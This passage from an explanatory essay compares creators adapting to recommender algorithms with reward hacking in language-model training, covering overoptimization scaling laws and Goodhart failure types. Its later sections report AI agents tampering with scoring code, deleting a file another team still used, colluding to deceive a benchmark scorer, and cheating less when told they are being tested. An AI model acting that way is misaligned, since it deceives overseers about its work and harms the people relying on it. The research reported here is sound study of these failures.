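On the second measure, a platform that relied on the usual method would have launched the worse algorithm. Zhan and colleagues developed a correction. They estimate *s* and *u* from the platform's past choices, predict viewers' reactions, and calculate what would happen if *W* were 1 for every video or 0 for every video. They then use the random assignment to reduce errors in these predictions. The corrected estimates agreed with the separate markets on all three measures.

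This solves the problem of measuring a new algorithm's effect on existing videos, but Zhan and colleagues treat the supply of content as fixed and leave its long-run response to future work. Even with a perfect correction, treated creators in a mixed test, like the Kenyan writers paid by the click, compete with rivals who still face the old incentives.

### Separate markets

Of these tests, only separate markets expose creators and their rivals to the full new incentive. The Reels test used a version of this design, in which users saw only videos by creators in their own group. In principle, a platform could run two such markets for months and compare what creators produce in each.

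Zhan and colleagues explain why platforms rarely run tests in separate markets of creators and viewers. Large platforms run hundreds of tests at once, so giving each its own market would leave too few people in each. Separate markets also reduce creators' audiences, give viewers less suitable videos, and require engineers to maintain several versions of the platform.

A small market may also behave differently from a large one. In the earlier example with two topics, nobody served the smaller topic when there were only two creators. A platform that tested a ranking in a very small market could conclude that the ranking drives out niche content, when the cause is the shortage of creators. The Weixin markets were large, each a third of the total, but the test lasted only eight days, which is long enough to measure clicks but probably too short for many creators to change what they make.

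### Simulating creators before launch

Hron and colleagues propose a pre-deployment audit, which calculates how creators would respond to a candidate model before anyone sees it. It uses their exposure game, in which creators choose what to make in order to get as many views as possible:

1. Train the candidate recommender on existing data and keep its list of numbers for each user's tastes.
2. Place simulated creators at random starting points.
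3. Move each creator's item a little in the direction that increases its exposure, and repeat until no item moves.
4. Check whether a small change could still help any creator, and examine the resulting content.

In the third step, each user pulls an item toward their tastes with a strength of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the user sees it. The pull is 0.25 for a user with a 50% chance and about 0.02 for one with a 2% or 98% chance. Creators therefore adapt mainly to users who may or may not see the item, and largely ignore those who are almost certain to see it or miss it.

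Hron and colleagues tried the audit on film ratings from 943 MovieLens users and listening data from 13,698 users of the music service LastFM, with 10 or 100 simulated creators. As their theory predicts, when the recommender explored a lot, creators in both datasets converged on content for the average user. With little exploration, their content varied more, though small groups sometimes made the same thing.

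The audit also found a side effect of describing each user with 50 numbers instead of 3. On MovieLens, where 71% of users are men, the change led creators to make content that suited men better than women. On LastFM, it favored content resembling the work of male artists. A test of prediction accuracy would not reveal either shift, because it uses items that creators made before the change.

Such an audit takes few resources and can't harm users, but its forecasts depend on how it models creators. The simulated creators know everyone's tastes, are equally skilled and can make any item they like. Real creators know much less, and a related model greatly overestimated how many more videos small creators would make when they got more exposure. The audit also represents an item only by the numbers the recommender uses, so it can't distinguish a better video from a better title if both change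 those numbers in the same way. It is more useful for comparing candidate models and deciding what to watch after a launch than for predicting the size of a change. Hron and colleagues also warn that creators could use the same method to game a real recommender.

### Performative power

If a platform has little influence over creators, it can safely ignore their response. *Performative Power* (2022) provides a way to measure such influence. In the notation of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, performative power is

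*P* = max over *f* of the average over *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_*f*(*u*))]

Here *f* is a change the platform could make, *u* is a participant, *z*(*u*) is what that participant does now, and *z*_*f*(*u*) is what they would do after the change. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and E is the expected value. Performative power, *P*, is therefore the most that a platform could change participants' behavior on average. It also limits how much a platform can gain by steering people, and that limit is zero when *P* is zero.

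Nobody can test every possible change, but the effect of any one change is a lower bound on *P*. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) obtained such a bound for web search in *An engine not a camera*. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results over five months and about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's first result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added ads or shopping boxes, clicks fell by 66%.

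These figures describe searchers, but they can also be used to estimate how much of a website's traffic Google can influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a site that gets 80% of its search traffic from Google, and 70% of that while it ranks first or second. Assuming an average loss of 0.8 × 66% in those two places, Google can influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 66%, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic. Such a site has a strong reason to adapt to Google's ranking, though the calculation doesn't show how much it would adapt.

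The definition applies to creators as well as users, with *z* standing for what a creator makes. But the results of an experiment on some participants apply to a full launch only if participants don't affect each other. That assumption is reasonable for searchers, who don't see each other's clicks, but not for creators who compete for the same views.

The answer would also depend on which behavior *z* records. YouTube's rule about ad breaks, for example, changed what creators' videos were about. A platform that measured only the number of uploads could miss such a change and conclude that it has little power over creators.

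## What does this show about training AI on a learned reward?

Developers of language models have much the same problem as platforms. They can't write down what makes an answer good, so they estimate it from people's judgments and optimize the estimate.

People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. In the usual design, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

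1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-*n* selection, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The other common method, reinforcement learning, changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, give the standard target as

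average score − *b* × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the trained model gives. It is zero if training has changed nothing. The developer uses *b* to set how strongly to discourage change.

### A reward that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can push this before the answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people, and its scores counted as true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gain in true reward over the starting model followed

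*d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* selection

*d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning

where *α* describes the early gains and *β* how quickly they turn into losses. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.1, true reward under best-of-*n* selection peaks at *d* = 5 and is back to zero at *d* = 10. The divergence of best-of-*n* selection is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so one can also work out how many answers this would take.

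| *d* | Gain in true reward | Answers to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | about 150 |
| 3 | 2.1 | about 22,000 |
| 5 | 2.5 | about 200 billion |
| 10 | 0 | more than 10⁴³ |

With a reward model this good, nobody could reach the peak by selection alone. A worse reward model has a larger *β*, and when *β* is 0.25, the peak comes after only about 150 answers. Reinforcement learning can also optimize much further than selection, because each step starts from the result of the last one. The reward model's score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watched only that score wouldn't notice the peak had passed.

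The researchers chose the formula for best-of-*n* selection using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the losses. A larger language model didn't overoptimize more. A divergence penalty worked no better than stopping the training early, though that result may depend on the settings.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

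### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, which the 2022 formulas leave out. They prove that, if true rewards follow a normal distribution,

gain ≤ *σ* √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

Here *σ* is the spread of true reward among possible answers, *K* is the divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Suppose *σ* is 1 and *p* is 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons, the gain can't exceed 3.3, and allowing a divergence above 5.3 doesn't raise this limit. With a million comparisons, the gain can't exceed 4.5, and allowing a divergence above 9.9 doesn't raise the limit. A hundred times as much data raises the limit on the gain by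 only about 37%.

Experiments supported this, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the people. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain achieved, while a straight line explained 57%. But a curve based on log *M* explained 99.0%, so the data support steeply diminishing returns more clearly than the exact formula.

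The theorem limits the gain but doesn't explain why true reward falls after the peak. One explanation is that a few of the reward model's errors are very large. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarizes mathematical results by El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) on strong optimization. The outcome depends on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, meaning which has the heavier tail. If quality has the heavier tail, choosing higher-scoring answers keeps finding better ones. As the errors' tail gets heavier, further optimization first becomes useless and then harmful.

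In a hypothetical example, the value of answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 answers exactly right. The remaining answer contains a trick that raises its score by 10 points and lowers its value by 2.

| Answers to choose from | Average value of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | −0.5 |

A developer who checked 500 random answers would have a 61% chance of finding no trick. Facebook had a similar problem with harmful posts. A few had scores so extreme that halving them made no difference.

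Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that developers need a fixed limit on optimization because nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The argument for a safety margin is good, but the claim about the default is more speculative, because the theorems cover particular families of distributions and nobody knows how heavy the tails are for a real system. Developers can also look for the turning point during training by having people judge new answers.

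### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton interpret their results using four types of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. All four have counterparts among creators.

| Type | What goes wrong | With a reward model | With a recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly luck | The top answer is often one that the model overrated | The top video is often one whose engagement the platform overestimated |
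| Extremal | The proxy works only within the usual range | Longer answers are better, but only up to a point | Comments usually show interest, but 16,000 of them may show outrage |
| Causal | A feature goes along with quality without producing it | Informative answers are longer, but padding adds no information | Good pages share a layout, but copying it doesn't improve a page |
| Adversarial | The optimizer deliberately manipulates the proxy | A model exploits a flaw in the scoring | An account begs for replies |

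Regressional failure can't explain the fall in true reward. If quality and error are both normally distributed and vary equally, an answer that scores two points above average is on average one point better, and average quality keeps rising with the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. They expected no adversarial failure because their models were too weak for it.

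Adversarial failure is routine among creators, and it now occurs in language models too. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models from several developers had exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models disavowed such strategies when asked, so ignorance of what users wanted doesn't explain the behavior.

### Agents that cheat

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, published cheating rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for 20 models working as agents. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table adds figures from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

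| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries an agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The order near the top is uncertain, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Heavy optimization evidently doesn't have to produce an agent that cheats often, although the figures don't show what the developers did differently.

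These rates don't test the formulas for overoptimization, because developers train agents partly with programs that check results, such as tests for code. An agent can exploit a flaw in such a program even if no reward model is involved.

Cheating rates also depend on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line telling Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark cut its cheating from 34% to 7% in a scenario designed to tempt it to cheat. The same line hardly affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. Low rates may therefore partly reflect a model's ability to recognize a test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its own rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some cases. All five models it tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

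What counts as cheating can depend on the wording of the task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to show its "ability to play chess", and Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition that limited "your own ability" to the model's own thinking, Astra used the program in none of five attempts. Some of what testers record as cheating may therefore be a reasonable reading of a vague instruction.

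### Creators and trained models compared

| | Creators and a recommender | A language model and a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Who optimizes? | People and firms, for their own ends | A training algorithm, run by the developer |
| How many optimizers? | Up to millions, in competition | Usually one |
| What restrains them? | Effort, money, conscience and reputation | A divergence penalty or an early stop |
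| Does the objective learn from its own effects? | Routinely, from engagement with the adapted content | Sometimes, from new judgments of the trained model's answers |
| Can the judged party leave? | Yes | No |
| Can anyone measure true value? | Only roughly, through surveys and ratings | Partly, since people can judge samples and programs can check some tasks |

The lesson that carries over best is that a proxy's accuracy on old data is a poor guide to its accuracy after optimization. Retitling a video can raise plays without improving the video, just as padding an answer can make it longer without making it better. In the CHASE simulation, the link between plays and quality weakened even though average quality hardly changed. Developers and platforms therefore both need a check that doesn't feed into the reward. Both also have reason for restraint. Stopping training early gives up some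 measured reward to keep the measure informative, much as a platform does when it gives a manipulable signal less weight than its past accuracy would justify.

Effort restrains a creator, and some changes take more of it than others. Tom needed a day to film the missing step and a minute to change the title. A divergence penalty restrains a model based only on how unlikely an answer was before training, so it treats a rare improvement and an equally rare trick alike. Under the standard target, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(score / *b*) and rescales the results. If all ordinary answers scored the same, a trick that appears in 0.1% of answers and adds 10 points would end up in 13% of them with *b* = 2, and in 96% with *b* = 1.

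Retraining helps a developer more than it helps a platform. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimate that splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds *βd* log *k* to true reward under reinforcement learning. With *α* = 1, *β* = 0.4 and *d* = 8, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.3 to 5.8. This assumes that each round works as well as the first, which they didn't test. Retraining should still help somewhat because people who judge the new answers can mark a trick as bad, whereas a platform that retrains on engagement counts angry comments as engagement.

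But people can mark only the tricks they notice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention a robotic hand that learned to win human judges' approval by only appearing to grasp a ball. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that reward models and the models trained on them can adapt to each other in ways that preserve such blind spots. The result would be stable but not optimal, like a recommender that keeps promoting clickbait.

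The lessons about creators leaving don't apply to AI training. A platform that drives away careful creators may never get them back, but a developer can return to a saved copy of the model. Threats to stop recommending a creator, and contracts that reward creators with attention, work only on someone who wants future income or an audience. A developer also can't rely on rivals' gaming to cancel out. If Ana and Tom both use bait, the better video may still rank first, but any trick in a model's answer still reaches the user.

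Results about how creators divide up topics apply only by analogy to training a single model, because that model has no competitors. They may become more relevant when several companies train models to win over the same audience, as in the simulations in *Moloch's Bargain*.

Copying is another, closer analogy. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Students in a ranking contest similarly copied the winning text. But 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, while a student who wanted to rank first would have had no reason to copy a losing text. Something besides the reward must have influenced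 the agents, perhaps a tendency to continue whatever is already in the shared record.

Such groups can also search for tricks together. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer.

### Motives, reputations and audiences

One could object that creators are too different from trained models to teach us anything about training. A reporter may cover a county hospital because it deserves coverage, and a YouTuber may avoid clickbait because subscribers would remember it. A model in training has only a score, with no subscribers or career to protect. On this view, we can't learn how such a model will behave by studying people who balance attention against other things they care about.

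Creators have motives besides scoring well with the recommender, which is a good reason not to assume that the size of any effect, such as small creators' weak response to extra exposure, carries over to AI training. But overoptimization doesn't depend on motives. Best-of-*n* selection only sorts finished answers by a proxy score, yet if that score has errors and there are enough answers to choose from, true reward can rise and then fall. Creators' other motives limit how hard they search for such errors, so their behavior probably understates how much training can exploit them.

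If so, the theoretical models of creators may suit trained systems better than they suit people. In these models, a creator cares only about exposure or pay and keeps adjusting until nothing more can be gained. One model greatly overestimated how strongly small creators respond to exposure. A system trained by reinforcement learning is closer to the creator in these models, although no one has tested whether they predict the results of such training.

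The point about audiences is harder to answer. A viewer who feels cheated can unsubscribe, which gives creators some reason to care about true value even when the ranking score doesn't measure it. In training, a user's later disappointment has no effect unless the developer collects reports of it and uses them. Instructions can replace some of this restraint, as they did when Hoang defined "your own ability" for Astra. But they are not always enough. One of El and Zou's models invented more numbers after training, despite an instruction to stay faithful to its source.
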